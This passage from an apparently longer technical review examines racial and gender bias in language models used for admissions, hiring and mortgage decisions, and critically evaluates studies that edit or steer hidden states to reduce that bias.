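| Race projection | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Whole state averaged | 29.30 | 44.50 | 37.25 | 47.00 | 33.50 |
| Random projection | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Averaging reduced the BiasScore by 58% in admissions and 38% in hiring, mainly by raising the acceptance of Black and Latino applicants. In admissions it went slightly too far and left Black applicants about 5 points ahead of White ones. (All the rates are multiples of 0.25, which suggests about 400 profiles per group, so differences of two or three points may be chance.)

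Projecting out the race subspace worked even better in admissions, but in hiring it made Gemma reject everyone, which is the only reason the BiasScore in that row is zero. Projecting out random dimensions had exactly the same effect in hiring, so we can't learn anything about race from this failure. In admissions, only the random projection broke the model, so the learned subspace there evidently held less of what Gemma needs to function.

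Averaging is safer for the same reason midpoint editing is. It deletes only the information that varies between inputs and keeps what they share, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains. A 500-dimensional projection can instead push the hidden states out of their normal range along many directions at once.

Neither the BiasScore nor the acceptance rates measure whether the edited model still prefers better applicants. A model that ignored both race and grades could do well on both metrics. Nguyen and Tan don't report how the decisions depended on qualifications after the edit, an important omission because the edit covers a quarter of the hidden state.

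Averaging the whole hidden state should make it identical at the final token for every applicant in a batch, yet White applicants stayed 13 points ahead of Black applicants in admissions. Perhaps the later layers recovered the names from earlier tokens, but then it is unclear why averaging only the race subspace worked so much better. Or the batches may have differed in racial make-up.

### When averaging reverses the bias

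In Llama, averaging lowered the admissions BiasScore from 14.20 to 9.58, but White applicants went from 5.5 points behind Asian applicants to 6 points ahead. In hiring, averaging raised the score from 26.79 to 37.84. Acceptance of Asian applicants fell from 83% to 20%, and acceptance of White applicants rose from 50% to 85%.

Averaging leaves no racial differences inside the subspace, so the reversed preference must come from the rest of the hidden state or from later layers. Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of a hidden state add up to the effect of the whole, so the rest of the state could have the opposite effect to the subspace. Suppose that the whole state shifts the decision 2 units toward Asian applicants and the learned subspace shifts it 3 units toward them. The rest must then shift it 1 unit toward White applicants, and averaging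 the subspace leaves that shift in place.

Training can select such subspaces because it often rewards a larger effect on the answer, even one larger than the effect of copying the whole hidden state. In six small models, Tanyel and Ayvaz examined 4,630 sites where copying the whole state had no clear effect. At 4,300 of these sites, a direction trained with the same kind of loss that Nguyen and Tan used had a clear effect.

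For example, suppose that two inputs have hidden states (0, 0) and (2, 0), and that the model's output depends only on the second coordinate. Copying the whole state from the second input into the first leaves the output unchanged, because the second coordinate is zero in both. But copying only the component along the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2, turns (0, 0) into (1, 1), which changes the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion, because the swap activates a pathway that the model was not using. They argue that the residual stream, where Nguyen and Tan searched, is less prone to it than the inside of a feed-forward layer.

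Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the term "illusion". They showed that its definition also covers directions that Makelov's group considered genuine, and argued that such effects are real facts about how networks represent information. For debiasing, the size of the effect matters more than whether it is called an illusion. One could check the race subspace by comparing its effect with that of copying the whole hidden state between two prompts that differ only in the name. If the subspace had the larger effect, averaging it would probably overshoot.

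### New tasks, new formats and stated race

If a model represented race the same way everywhere, a subspace found in one setting should work in others. Nguyen and Tan tested this by moving Gemma's subspaces between admissions and hiring, between profiles written as sentences and as bulleted lists, and between prompts that imply race through the applicant's name and prompts that state it. The changes in acceptance are in percentage points.

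| Subspace learned on → tested on | BiasScore, no edit | Race averaging | Change in acceptance | Random projection | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions → hiring | 7.28 | 2.67 | +4.25 | 3.95 | +5.69 |
| Sentences → list | 9.50 | 3.11 | −37.19 | 6.52 | +23.00 |
| Names → stated race | 22.32 | 4.83 | +20.50 | 23.03 | −5.25 |
| Hiring → admissions | 11.91 | 8.32 | +0.38 | 13.32 | −36.75 |
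| List → sentences | 10.94 | 6.44 | +2.06 | 11.99 | −42.31 |
| Stated race → names | 12.04 | 4.41 | +12.44 | 17.36 | −9.94 |

The success Nguyen and Tan report in moving from admissions to hiring is modest. Projecting out random dimensions had nearly the same effect in this test, leaving all four groups with acceptance rates between 70% and 72%.

The move from sentences to lists failed because the acceptance rate fell along with the BiasScore, from 41% to under 4%. One possible reason is that, in the list format, the subspace also contained information about qualifications. Averaging would then make every applicant look like the average one, whom a model that accepts 41% of applicants probably rejects. Llama's results fit this explanation, since it accepted 70% of job applicants before averaging with the admissions subspace and all of them afterward.

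The two formats also differed in content. The sentence version gave the university's acceptance rate as 1% and asked the model to be very selective, while the list version gave 20% and asked it to consider carefully. The subspace worked fairly well in the opposite direction, from lists to sentences. White applicants had been 13 points ahead of Black applicants, and the edit brought the two groups within a point of each other.

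Stating race outright changed the bias itself. Gemma had favoured White names, but it accepted only 19% of applicants described as White, compared with 57% to 71% of the other groups. Averaging with the subspace learned from names brought White acceptance up to 69%. Averaging the whole hidden state reduced the BiasScore almost as much, however, so the result isn't good evidence that the subspace held race in both settings. (For Llama, the published acceptance rates for stated race are identical to those for names under every edit, which looks like a copying error.)

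Swapping the subspace between two applicants transferred even less well than averaging did, and in several settings it was no more accurate than swapping a random subspace. Nguyen and Tan point out that a swap is the harder test. Disturbing part of the race information can be enough to debias a decision, but a swap has to replace it with the right information.

Later work makes the failure with stated race less surprising. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) signalled race to three models through names, dialect, earlier conversations or explicit labels, and measured how each cue shifted the models' advice on each question. The shifts depended more on the kind of cue than on the race it signalled. For the same group, shifts from different kinds of cue had an average correlation of 0.66, while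 shifts for Black and White users with the same kind of cue had a correlation of 0.98.

Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found a related split inside three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Probes trained on explicit mentions of race pointed towards words such as "Asian" and "African", while probes trained on indirect cues, such as a patient's language or country of birth, pointed towards names of countries. The two kinds of probe identified sets of neurons that only partly overlapped.

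These findings don't explain why changing the format matters when the names stay the same. The size of the subspaces may be part of the reason. In a study of reasoning from examples in Llama-3.1 70B, *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) found that enlarging a subspace strengthened its effect on the output, but that the largest one tested was much less consistent across contexts. A 500-dimensional race subspace could likewise include many directions that matter only for one prompt. Smaller subspaces might transfer better. Karvonen and Marks successfully applied single race and gender directions to new hiring prompts.

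## Race and gender directions in résumé screening

The race subspaces that Nguyen and Tan learned transferred poorly between prompts, so Karvonen and Marks gave their own method a harder test. They estimated race and gender directions from short invented scenarios, then used them to edit four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters while the models screened real résumés. The edit nearly closed the racial gap in interview rates in all four models.

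### The audit

The résumés came from the information technology section of an existing collection. Karvonen and Marks excluded nine very long ones and made four versions of each of the remaining 111, changing the name, pronouns and email address to indicate a Black or White, male or female candidate. In one example, the same military IT specialist's résumé appears under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. The model then outputs a decision on whether to interview the candidate. In most runs, each group's interview rate is based on 222 decisions, so changing one decision moves the rate by 0.45 percentage points.

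Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal. Another warned against both favouring historically disadvantaged groups and discriminating against them. In a simple prompt these instructions seemed to be enough, because the average racial gap was below 2 points in each of the four models.

The gaps came back when the prompt described a real employer. Karvonen and Marks added the name of a company, such as Meta or General Motors, and text from its careers page. Some versions also told the model to accept only candidates in about the top 10%. With the Meta text, Mistral Small 24B's racial gap rose from 1.9 to 11.6 points on average, and to 14.9 points with one of the instructions. Even with the explicit warning against favouring disadvantaged groups, Gemma-3 12B selected 70.7% of Black candidates and 60.8% of White candidates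 for interview.

Three commercial models, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash (all since superseded), had average gaps of 6 to 9 points with the Meta text. Asking for a short explanation before the answer reduced the gaps. Karvonen and Marks describe the result as no measurable bias, although GPT-4o still had an average gap of 3.8 points in their detailed figures. Adding the demand for selectivity raised the gaps again, to between 4 and 8 points. The explanations never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés where Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's identity.

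Every substantial gap favoured Black candidates over White ones or women over men. The cause is unknown. The language about diversity on Meta's careers page does not seem to explain the gaps, because they stayed about the same size in the commercial models after Karvonen and Marks deleted that language, and they also appeared with text from Palantir for a job in Texas.

### Two directions at every layer

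The directions come from 116 paragraph-long scenarios, which Tamkin and colleagues had generated with a language model for an earlier study of discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. At each layer, the method works as follows:

1. Run the model on versions of the scenarios about each group, and average the hidden states over all tokens to get the group means m₁ and m₂.
2. Divide each coordinate of m₁ − m₂ by that coordinate's standard deviation, and scale the result to length 1. Doing this for race gives a direction r, and doing it for gender gives a direction g.
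3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. Call these midpoints c for race and d for gender.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every token's hidden state to both midpoints:

h′ = h − (h·r − c)r − (h·g − d)g

This is midpoint editing with two directions at once. It sets both components exactly to their midpoints only if r and g are orthogonal. If their cosine is 0.2 and a hidden state lies 5 units from the gender midpoint, its race component ends up 1 unit from the race midpoint. Karvonen and Marks don't report the cosine, but a small overlap would cause only a small error.

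Dividing by the standard deviations has a larger side effect, which is that r can point away from the difference between the group means. Suppose the means differ by (3, 1) and the two coordinates have standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. The division gives (1, 2) as the direction of r. After the edit, both groups have the same component along r, but their means still differ by (2, −1), which is 71% of the original distance. Unlike LEACE, the method is therefore not linear erasure, and race may well remain readable in the edited hidden states.

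### Why zero disabled Gemma-3

Karvonen and Marks chose midpoints because zeroing had disabled the Gemma-3 models. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) offer a general explanation in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, where they point out that hidden states often lie far from the origin.

As an invented example, suppose a hidden state has length 500 and a component of 400 along r. The two groups average 400 and 410 along r. Midpoint editing moves the component from 400 to 405, a change of about 1%. Zeroing moves it by 400, which is 40 times the difference between the groups.

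Zeroing also distorts the rest of the vector. Each layer rescales its input to a standard size before using it. Zeroing shrinks this vector's length from 500 to 300, so after rescaling, the rest of the vector is 1.67 times as large as it would normally be. With midpoint editing, the length becomes 504 and the rest hardly changes. Repeating the distortion from zeroing at every token and layer could easily disable a model.

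This fits Karvonen and Marks's suspicion about Gemma-3's large activations. The explanation is likely but untested, because they don't report the sizes of the components along r and g. Dividing by the standard deviations also reduced the Gemma-3 models' losses on exam questions.

### What the edit changed

The table gives the average racial gap over the four anti-bias instructions, in percentage points. A positive number means the gap is in favour of Black candidates. The last column gives accuracy on the exam questions in MMLU. Arrows point from the value before the edit to the value after it.

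| Model | Simple prompt, no edit | Meta | Meta, college only | General Motors, selective | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 → −0.5 | 2.3 → 0.3 | 5.3 → 0.5 | 75.67% → 75.19% |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 → 0.2 | 7.6 → −2.1 | 5.3 → −0.6 | 73.19% → 69.48% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 → 0.5 | 2.6 → 1.0 | 2.5 → 0.0 | 77.29% → 76.18% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 → −0.6 | 7.6 → −1.0 | 5.7 → 0.2 | 79.92% → 79.82% |

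In the "college only" test, Karvonen and Marks removed the personal details and added a line about membership of the alumni network of a historically Black university (Howard or Morehouse) or a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The edit still worked, although its directions came from scenarios that signalled race through names. Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a university also signals prestige and region, but regard the fact that a race-specific edit worked as their best evidence that the gap came from race. In Gemma-3 12B the gap reversed slightly, perhaps because those other signals remained.

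Karvonen and Marks report that the remaining bias is typically under 1% and always below 2.5%. This is true of the averages, but gaps in opposite directions cancel out. With the Meta text, the edited Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 under another, yet its average gender gap was only 0.7 points in favour of women. The average size of its four gender gaps, ignoring direction, fell only from 2.6 to 2.3 points. By the same calculation, its average race gap fell from 10.3 to 1.6 points, so the main result still holds. Mistral's average gender gap fell from 6.8 to 2.4 points.

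Every run with the edit also included one of the anti-bias instructions, so the results reflect the combined effect of the edit and an instruction. Karvonen and Marks report no comparison with random directions. However, general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation for Mistral's results, because its MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.10 points.

### Effects on everyone's chances

With the simple prompts, where there was little bias to remove, the edit changed the average interview rate by at most 1.8 percentage points. With the Meta text, the rate changed more, falling from 39.7% to 32.9% in Mistral and rising from 53.5% to 67.0% in Gemma-3 12B.

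Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to correcting bias. This fits Mistral, where the rate for Black candidates fell from 45.5% to 32.7%, close to the rate for White candidates, which barely moved. But in Gemma-3 12B, the rate rose both for White candidates, from 48.3% to 66.9%, and for Black candidates, whom the model already favoured, from 58.6% to 67.1%. This suggests that the edit also made the model more lenient overall. In the General Motors test, it raised Gemma-3 12B's overall interview rate from 59% to 74%, even though the model was told to select only the top 10%.

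We can't tell whether the edited models still prefer better candidates, because the average can stay stable while a model selects different people, and the résumés have no independent quality ratings. MMLU tests knowledge and reasoning, which are only loosely related to judging résumés. The prompts also lacked detailed job descriptions, so the models often had little to compare a candidate's skills with.

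### Does one direction per layer mean one dimension?

The audit has only two racial groups, so a single direction separates their means. The output is also a yes-or-no decision, and one direction can be enough to influence it. The same edit might fail with four groups, and Karvonen and Marks suggest that future work could edit whole subspaces.

Repeating the edit at every layer further weakens the inference. Suppose race information occupies a plane, and the directions at layers 10 and 11 lie along its two axes. Each edit removes one dimension, so a signal that passes through both layers loses both. Gemma-3 12B has 48 layers, so the edits could in principle remove up to 48 dimensions of race information, though they would remove little more than one if the directions at all layers were nearly parallel.

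Karvonen and Marks don't report how similar the directions from different layers are. Using the same direction at every layer would test this directly. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, a study of mortgage decisions by the same model, Gemma-3 12B. They found that average activation differences between Black and White applicants from layers 40 to 46 could change decisions when added at layer 24. Directions from distant layers therefore share some effects, but two directions can overlap enough to do that and still span a plane.

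The results support the narrower claim that moving one race component per layer to its midpoint is enough to remove most of the racial gap in these decisions. The hidden states may still contain other race information that does not affect the answer.

Because the edit covers every layer, it also doesn't show which layers matter. Karvonen and Marks explored this separately with sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a hidden state into many simpler features. In the models that later proved more biased, features related to race or gender about a quarter of the way through the model seemed to influence the decision more. They treat this only as a lead, because they had few models and many ways to run the analysis.

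### Why these directions may have transferred

Neither paper tests why this edit transferred to new prompts but the edit in the admissions study often did not. The studies differ in several ways, so the following explanations are hypotheses.

Nguyen and Tan edited only the final token's activation at one layer, so later layers could still get information about the applicant's race from the name tokens. Karvonen and Marks edited every token at every layer, so attention could not bring that information back from unedited tokens. This difference might explain why bias survived or even reversed in the admissions study, but it doesn't explain why the edit in that study sometimes made a model reject nearly everyone.

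The size of the edit may explain those rejections if the 500-dimensional subspace also held information about qualifications. Two directions out of several thousand can hold much less of that information.

How the researchers found the directions could matter too. Distributed alignment search can pick up features that affect decisions only in its training prompts. Karvonen and Marks averaged activations over all tokens in a varied set of scenarios, then subtracted one group's average from the other's, which tends to cancel details of wording that don't depend on race.

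Karvonen and Marks also used larger models, with 12 to 27 billion parameters instead of 2 or 3 billion, and larger models may represent race more consistently across contexts. The tests of transfer also differed in difficulty. Nguyen and Tan compared four groups and sometimes stated race outright, whereas Karvonen and Marks always compared two and signalled race through names or colleges. Applying the two-direction edit to Nguyen and Tan's small models and original prompts would separate the effect of the method from that of model size.

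### Follow-up work in 2026

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, partly replicated the audit but didn't edit any hidden states. They tested seven models, including both sizes of Gemma-3, on 1,336 pairs of résumés and job descriptions from Karvonen and Marks, looking for biases that the models' written reasoning rarely cited. A language model suggested attributes that might sway a decision, and the team then tested versions of each résumé with and without them.

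Arcuschin and colleagues found such a gender bias in five of the seven models, always in favour of women, and such a racial bias in five, always in favour of Black candidates. Most of the effects were 3 to 5 points, smaller than the 6 to 12 points that Karvonen and Marks found. Arcuschin and colleagues attribute the difference to letting the models reason before answering, and say their figures are lower bounds because their statistical filters were strict.

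Which group a model favours may depend on the model's generation. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports an audit of 14 models with over 24,000 matched applications per model. Among OpenAI's models, the racial gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White candidates in 2023 to 0.61 points in favour of Black candidates in 2024, and had disappeared by 2026. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while models from 2024 onwards favoured women or had no gender gap. However, a model with no gap under one kind of prompt may have one under another, as the effect of Meta's careers page showed.

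An experiment with recommendation systems suggests caution about editing hidden states. In *Fair on the Surface?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) gave models a person's history of books, films or games and changed only the stated gender, age or race. Steering made the hidden states for the two versions up to eight times more similar, but it made the recommended lists more different in every condition tested.

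One possible explanation is that Lu and colleagues measured similarity by the cosine between hidden states. Adding the same large vector to both states raises the cosine without removing the difference between them. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding (5, 5) to each gives (6, 5) and (5, 6), which have a cosine of 0.98, although the difference between them is still (1, −1). A later layer could respond to that difference as before, or more strongly if the added vector pushed the layer into an unusual state. Karvonen and Marks judged their edit by interview decisions, so their result doesn't depend on such a similarity measure.

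## Race differences inside a mortgage model with equal approval rates

A model can treat two groups equally while its hidden states for them differ. Tripathy and Buckmann, two Bank of England researchers writing in a personal capacity, describe such a case in a preliminary draft from May 2026. They asked Gemma-3 12B, one of the models from the résumé audit, to approve or deny mortgages. Its decisions hardly depended on whether the applicant's name was typical of Black or White Americans. But its hidden states differed between the two sets of names, and adding a greatly enlarged copy of that difference turned approvals into denials.

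Tripathy and Buckmann claim more than their experiments support. They conclude that fair outputs can hide a bias that can still affect decisions, and that auditors should examine a model's internals too.

### Equal approvals on one prompt

The test used 1,500 matched pairs of invented applications. Both applications in a pair had the same credit score, income, county, loan amount and loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a share of the property's value). Only the names differed, with one drawn from a list of 15 Black-associated names and the other from a list of 15 White-associated names. Tripathy and Buckmann limited the model's answer to two tokens, A for approve and B for deny. They also recorded the margin, the model's score for A minus its score for B.

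Gemma-3 approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Only 22 pairs received different decisions, 12 favouring the White name and 10 the Black name. With so few disagreements, a true gap of even one percentage point on this prompt is unlikely. The margins were also about equal. Approval rose with the credit score, so the equal rates did not come from ignoring the applications. The version of Gemma-3 without instruction training approved everyone, which also made its rates equal.

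The result covers one prompt and one kind of decision. In the résumé audit, the same model showed almost no racial gap until the prompt described a real employer. Lenders also set interest rates, which can differ by race even when approval rates are equal. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, gave 197 simulated mortgage applications to five open models from 2024 and stated each applicant's race. All five models quoted higher average interest rates to Black applicants, by 5 to 32 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

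A simpler test gave Mistral 7B only a credit score and a race. At low credit scores, the model quoted Black applicants higher interest rates but was also more confident about approving their loans. An audit of approvals alone would have found a bias in favor of Black applicants. Tripathy and Buckmann don't report a test of interest rates.

Stating race outright may also matter. An earlier mortgage audit by Bowen, Price and colleagues also stated race and found that it affected a language model's output, whereas Gemma-3 was given applicants' names but not their race.

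### How the difference grows

For each pair, Tripathy and Buckmann took the hidden states of the prompt's final token and subtracted the White-name version from the Black-name version. They then averaged over all pairs to get one vector per layer:

μ(l) = average of [h_Black(l) − h_White(l)]

This is the difference between the group means, before scaling to length 1. Its length starts at about zero because both prompts end with the same token, and information about the name reaches that token only through attention. The length grows to about 1,200 just before the last of the 48 layers, then falls to about 8 at the end.

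Tripathy and Buckmann interpret the growth as the model amplifying race, and the final fall as a safeguard that suppresses it. But hidden states as a whole also tend to grow as each layer adds to them. By the draft's own figures, the race difference is about 1% of the size of a hidden state at both layer 24 and layer 46. Between those layers it therefore grew in absolute terms, but not relative to everything else. (A difference of 1,200 that makes up 1% of a hidden state implies a total length of about 120,000, which fits Karvonen and Marks's suspicion that Gemma-3 has unusually large activations.)

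The fall at the end may come from how the software reports the last layer. Tripathy and Buckmann ran Gemma-3 with a Hugging Face library. The company's *Model outputs* documentation says that some models normalise the last hidden state before returning it, and a copy of the Gemma-3 code hosted on Hugging Face includes this step. Normalising rescales the whole vector, so if it shrinks a hidden state from 120,000 to 800, a race difference of 1,200 shrinks to 8 and is still 1% of the total.

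The draft doesn't specify whether its last value comes from before or after this step. But it reports the cosine similarity between the two hidden states in a pair, which doesn't change when both are rescaled by a common factor. The cosine is close to 1 at every layer and dips slightly at the last, whereas it should rise there if the last layer were removing the race difference.

A model has to distinguish Tamika from Todd to write either of them a letter, so a difference in hidden states does not by itself amount to bias.

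### Forty times the natural difference

To test whether the difference affects decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann steered the model by adding a multiple α of μ at one layer at a time. In their sample of 100 pairs, the model had approved 32 applicants with White names and 31 with Black names. Steering the 32 White approvals in the Black direction with α = 40 turned nearly all of them into denials when applied at a layer from 18 to 24. Steering at early or late layers had little effect.

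The natural difference corresponds to α = 1, but the smallest α in the steering experiment was 5. At α = 40, the added vector is about 40% as long as the hidden state. The audit had in effect already tested α = 1, because swapping a White name for a Black one moves the hidden state by μ on average. That swap changed 22 of 1,500 decisions, about equally in both directions. The steering experiment therefore shows that Gemma-3 contains a direction that lowers approval when amplified, but not that the model's ordinary representation of race influences its ordinary decisions.

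Tripathy and Buckmann also report that hostile instructions and light retraining could make the model discriminate, which is more direct evidence of a practical risk.

### Late differences at a middle layer

The race difference vector is longest in the late layers, where steering has little effect. To test whether it is left-over noise there or a usable signal that the model no longer uses, Tripathy and Buckmann added the difference vectors from layers 40, 42, 44 and 46 at layer 24. The vector from layer 46 turned all 32 approvals into denials at α = 10, which was better than layer 24's own vector did. They conclude that the late layers hold an amplified race signal that the model has learned not to use.

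The comparison favors the late layers because their vectors are much longer. Suppose the layer 24 vector has a length of 100 (the draft gives no exact figure). It is about 1% as long as the hidden state, so the hidden state has a length of about 10,000. Ten times the layer 46 vector is then 12,000, which is longer than the hidden state it is added to and three times the strongest intervention with layer 24's own vector. This could overwrite much of the hidden state's information about the application. Scaling all the vectors to the same length would show whether the late ones carry a stronger signal, and random vectors of that length would show how much effect damage to the hidden state can have by itself.

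Steering may also fail in late layers for a simpler reason, which probably applied to FairSteer too: the answer is largely fixed by then.

### Is the effect asymmetric?

Tripathy and Buckmann tried four combinations of applicants and directions. If the model treated the groups symmetrically, they expected the two kinds of approval to give similar results, and likewise the two kinds of denial. Only one combination had a large effect, which they interpret as a hidden bias in one direction.

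However, a single direction that lowers approval would not produce the pattern they expected. Adding it should turn approvals into denials, while subtracting it should leave approvals unchanged. The table compares these predictions with the results.

| Applications | Pushed towards | Expected if the Black direction lowers approval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White names, approved | Black | Become denials | Nearly all became denials |
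| Black names, approved | White | Stay approved | Little effect |
| White names, denied | Black | Stay denied | Little effect |
| Black names, denied | White | Become approvals | Little effect |

(The draft's wording about Black approvals is garbled, but it appears to report little effect.)

Three of the four results are what we would expect from a symmetric linear effect. The exception, in the last row, could be due to how far the applications start from the decision threshold. If approved applications have margins near 1 and denied ones near −6, a push of 3 toward the opposite decision reverses the approvals but not the denials, whatever the applicants' race. About 70% of the applications were denied, and some of those applicants had very low credit scores. Establishing an asymmetry would require comparing applications that start equally far from the threshold, which the draft doesn't do.

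The push in the second row is as long as the one in the first but points in the opposite direction, and most approvals did not change. This counts against the idea that any large disturbance makes Gemma-3 deny applications.

In Qwen2.5-14B, which also had equal approval rates, the pattern was reversed. Steering worked best on applications with Black names, and in later layers. If the direction encoded a stereotype about creditworthiness that both models had learned from similar text, we would expect the same pattern in both. In the résumé audit, Gemma-3 12B's larger racial gaps also favoured Black candidates. The effect of strong steering may therefore depend more on the model and task than on any fixed stereotype about race.

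Llama-3.1-8B also had equal approval rates and a growing race difference, but steering disrupted its answers. At the layers where its decisions were sensitive to steering, the combined probability of A and B fell below one half, so the model would usually have given some other answer. Tripathy and Buckmann suspect that the model is too small. Forcing a choice between A and B can hide this failure, because the model will seem to make a decision even when its output no longer makes sense.

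### What the placebo rules out

Tripathy and Buckmann tested whether any two lists of names would produce a difference vector that can change decisions. As a placebo, they repeated the procedure with both names in each pair drawn from the same racial group. The resulting vectors were much shorter, both in absolute terms and relative to the hidden states, and turned far fewer approvals into denials, so the effect doesn't arise from just any change of name.

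But the placebo vectors differ from the race vector in length as well as direction. Multiplying each by 40 makes the intervention smaller for the shorter ones, so their weaker effect might come only from their length. They may be short because of how they were built. If each pair takes two names at random from one list, every name appears about equally often on each side of the subtraction, so the average difference tends towards zero. A stronger placebo test would scale all the vectors to the same length.

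It would also help to compare groups of names that differ in something other than race. The Black and White lists may differ in the social class or age the names suggest, or in how often they appear in the training text. Pairs of names from the same list can't test for these differences, because most of what separates the two lists cancels out.

Tripathy and Buckmann used ready-made sparse autoencoders to try to identify what the vector contains. They ranked the features at layers 12, 24, 31 and 41 by how much they varied with race after accounting for the financial details. None of the top features had an obvious connection to race. They suggest that race may be spread over many features, or that autoencoders with about 16,000 features are too coarse. A difference of 1% could also be lost in the autoencoders' reconstruction error.

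Race could be spread over many features and still need few dimensions. For example, fifty weak features that always shift together in the same proportions form a single direction. The steering experiments used one direction per layer, and Tripathy and Buckmann didn't test whether a second would add anything.

They also did not project the direction out. Approval rates were already equal across races, so removing the direction could not have made the average outcome much fairer, but it would have shown whether the model's equal decisions depend on the race information.

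### Closing a gap in interest rates

Cook and Kazinnik did have a gap in approval rates between White and Black applicants to close. They computed a race direction for each layer from the principal components of the differences between matched prompts, and added a small multiple of it to the hidden states. Adding the same vector to every application would leave the difference between the groups' hidden states at that layer unchanged, so they steered only one group's applications, White or Black, and compared the resulting rates with the other group's unedited rates.

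The table gives the average size of the interest rate difference within a pair, in basis points, when the full application stated the applicant's race.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32.4 | 9.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 14.0 | 3.9 |
| Command R | 23.5 | 12.8 |
| Command R+ | 17.6 | 12.0 |

Across all tests, the edit reduced the gap by about a third on average. When the only cue to race was the applicant's university (Howard or Brigham Young), the gaps were mostly smaller and the edit usually reduced them less.

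These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Cook and Kazinnik tried multiples from −0.2 to 0.2 for each model and prompt and kept the one that gave the smallest gap on the same applications. The best multiple changed sign from case to case, so a lender couldn't choose one and reuse it. The lender would also need to know each applicant's race to decide whose hidden states to edit. The experiment shows that a race direction can affect rates in some models without a very large multiple, but the multiples aren't comparable with Tripathy and Buckmann's because the two teams scaled their vectors differently.

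Cook and Kazinnik also mapped where the race direction is strongest in Mistral 7B. For approvals, it was strongest mainly in the last few layers, and for interest rates, also in some very early layers. The map shows where the direction has large coordinates, but changing it there may not affect the answer. In Gemma-3, the race difference vector was longest in the layers where steering had the least effect.

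### Making a model more aware of race

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligned but Blind* that removing information about race from a model can backfire. The usual reasoning for removing it is that a model can't discriminate by race without it. The researchers compared Llama 3 base models with their aligned versions, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers.

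They wrote 9,232 prompts of two kinds. An explicit prompt asks whether the model agrees that, for example, "black" is more related to a grenade and "white" to a portable cassette player. An implicit prompt lists the two objects and asks the model to write "black" or "white" after each, using each word once. Alignment lowered the 70B model's rate of biased answers to explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%. But on implicit prompts, the share of answers that paired "black" with the weapon, the negative word or the guilty word rose from 64.1% to 91.4% (random pairing would give 50%).

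Sun and colleagues suspected that the aligned model represented "black" and "white" as colours. To check this in the 8B models, they copied the hidden states for these words from the implicit prompts into a question about whether an unnamed word refers to race or colour. Their race-blind score is the resulting change in the probability of "color" minus the change in the probability of "race", averaged over the layers they copied from. A positive score means the hidden state represents the word more as a colour than as a race.

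| Words in the implicit prompt | Biased answers, aligned 70B | Race-blind score, aligned 8B | Race-blind score, base 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Black" and "white" | 91.4% | 0.188 | −0.022 |
| The same, with an instruction to treat them as colours | 93.6% | 0.189 | −0.022 |
| Names such as DeShawn and Jake | 38.5% | −0.345 | −0.038 |

The aligned model treated the ambiguous words almost exactly like colours. With names, it recognised race and paired the Black name with the negative item less than half the time. Sun and colleagues propose that recognising race activates what the model learned in safety training, and that the ambiguous words do not activate it.

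The comparison with the base model is less convincing. Its score is near zero in all three rows, even for names, which have no colour meaning. This may mean that the base model hardly responds to the test, rather than representing both meanings as Sun and colleagues suggest. When they had the 70B models describe their own hidden states, the aligned model gave 74% fewer descriptions related to race on implicit prompts. But it also gave 60% fewer on explicit prompts, so part of the drop may reflect a trained tendency to avoid mentioning race.

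Their intervention is better evidence. In the aligned 8B model, replacing the hidden states for "black" and "white" with those from the phrase "Race: black and white" lowered the rate of biased pairings from 97.3% to 71.2%. The replacement worked best in early layers, such as 5 to 14, and did little after layer 18, perhaps because attention had already copied the colour meaning to other tokens. The rate was still far from 50%, so making the racial meaning explicit removed only part of the bias.

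Retraining a small number of weights on 431 examples lowered the rate further, to 42.4%. However, many of the example answers went beyond treating "black" and "white" as races and described how Black and White people are treated unequally, so the model may have learned to talk about discrimination instead of just recognising race. When Sun and colleagues retrained all layers or only the late ones, the model failed to give a clear answer to about 17% of the test questions on explicit bias, compared with 0.7% before. Retraining only the early layers kept this to 3.7% and reduced implicit bias just as much.

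Whether the original pairings were racial bias is also debatable. People link black with death and white with innocence in contexts unrelated to race, and the model made the same pairings when instructed to treat black and white only as colours. Sun and colleagues count an association as biased if someone could plausibly read it as racial. By that standard, the aligned model is more biased than the base model, but the test can't distinguish a stereotype about Black people from an association with the colour.

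### What this means for removal

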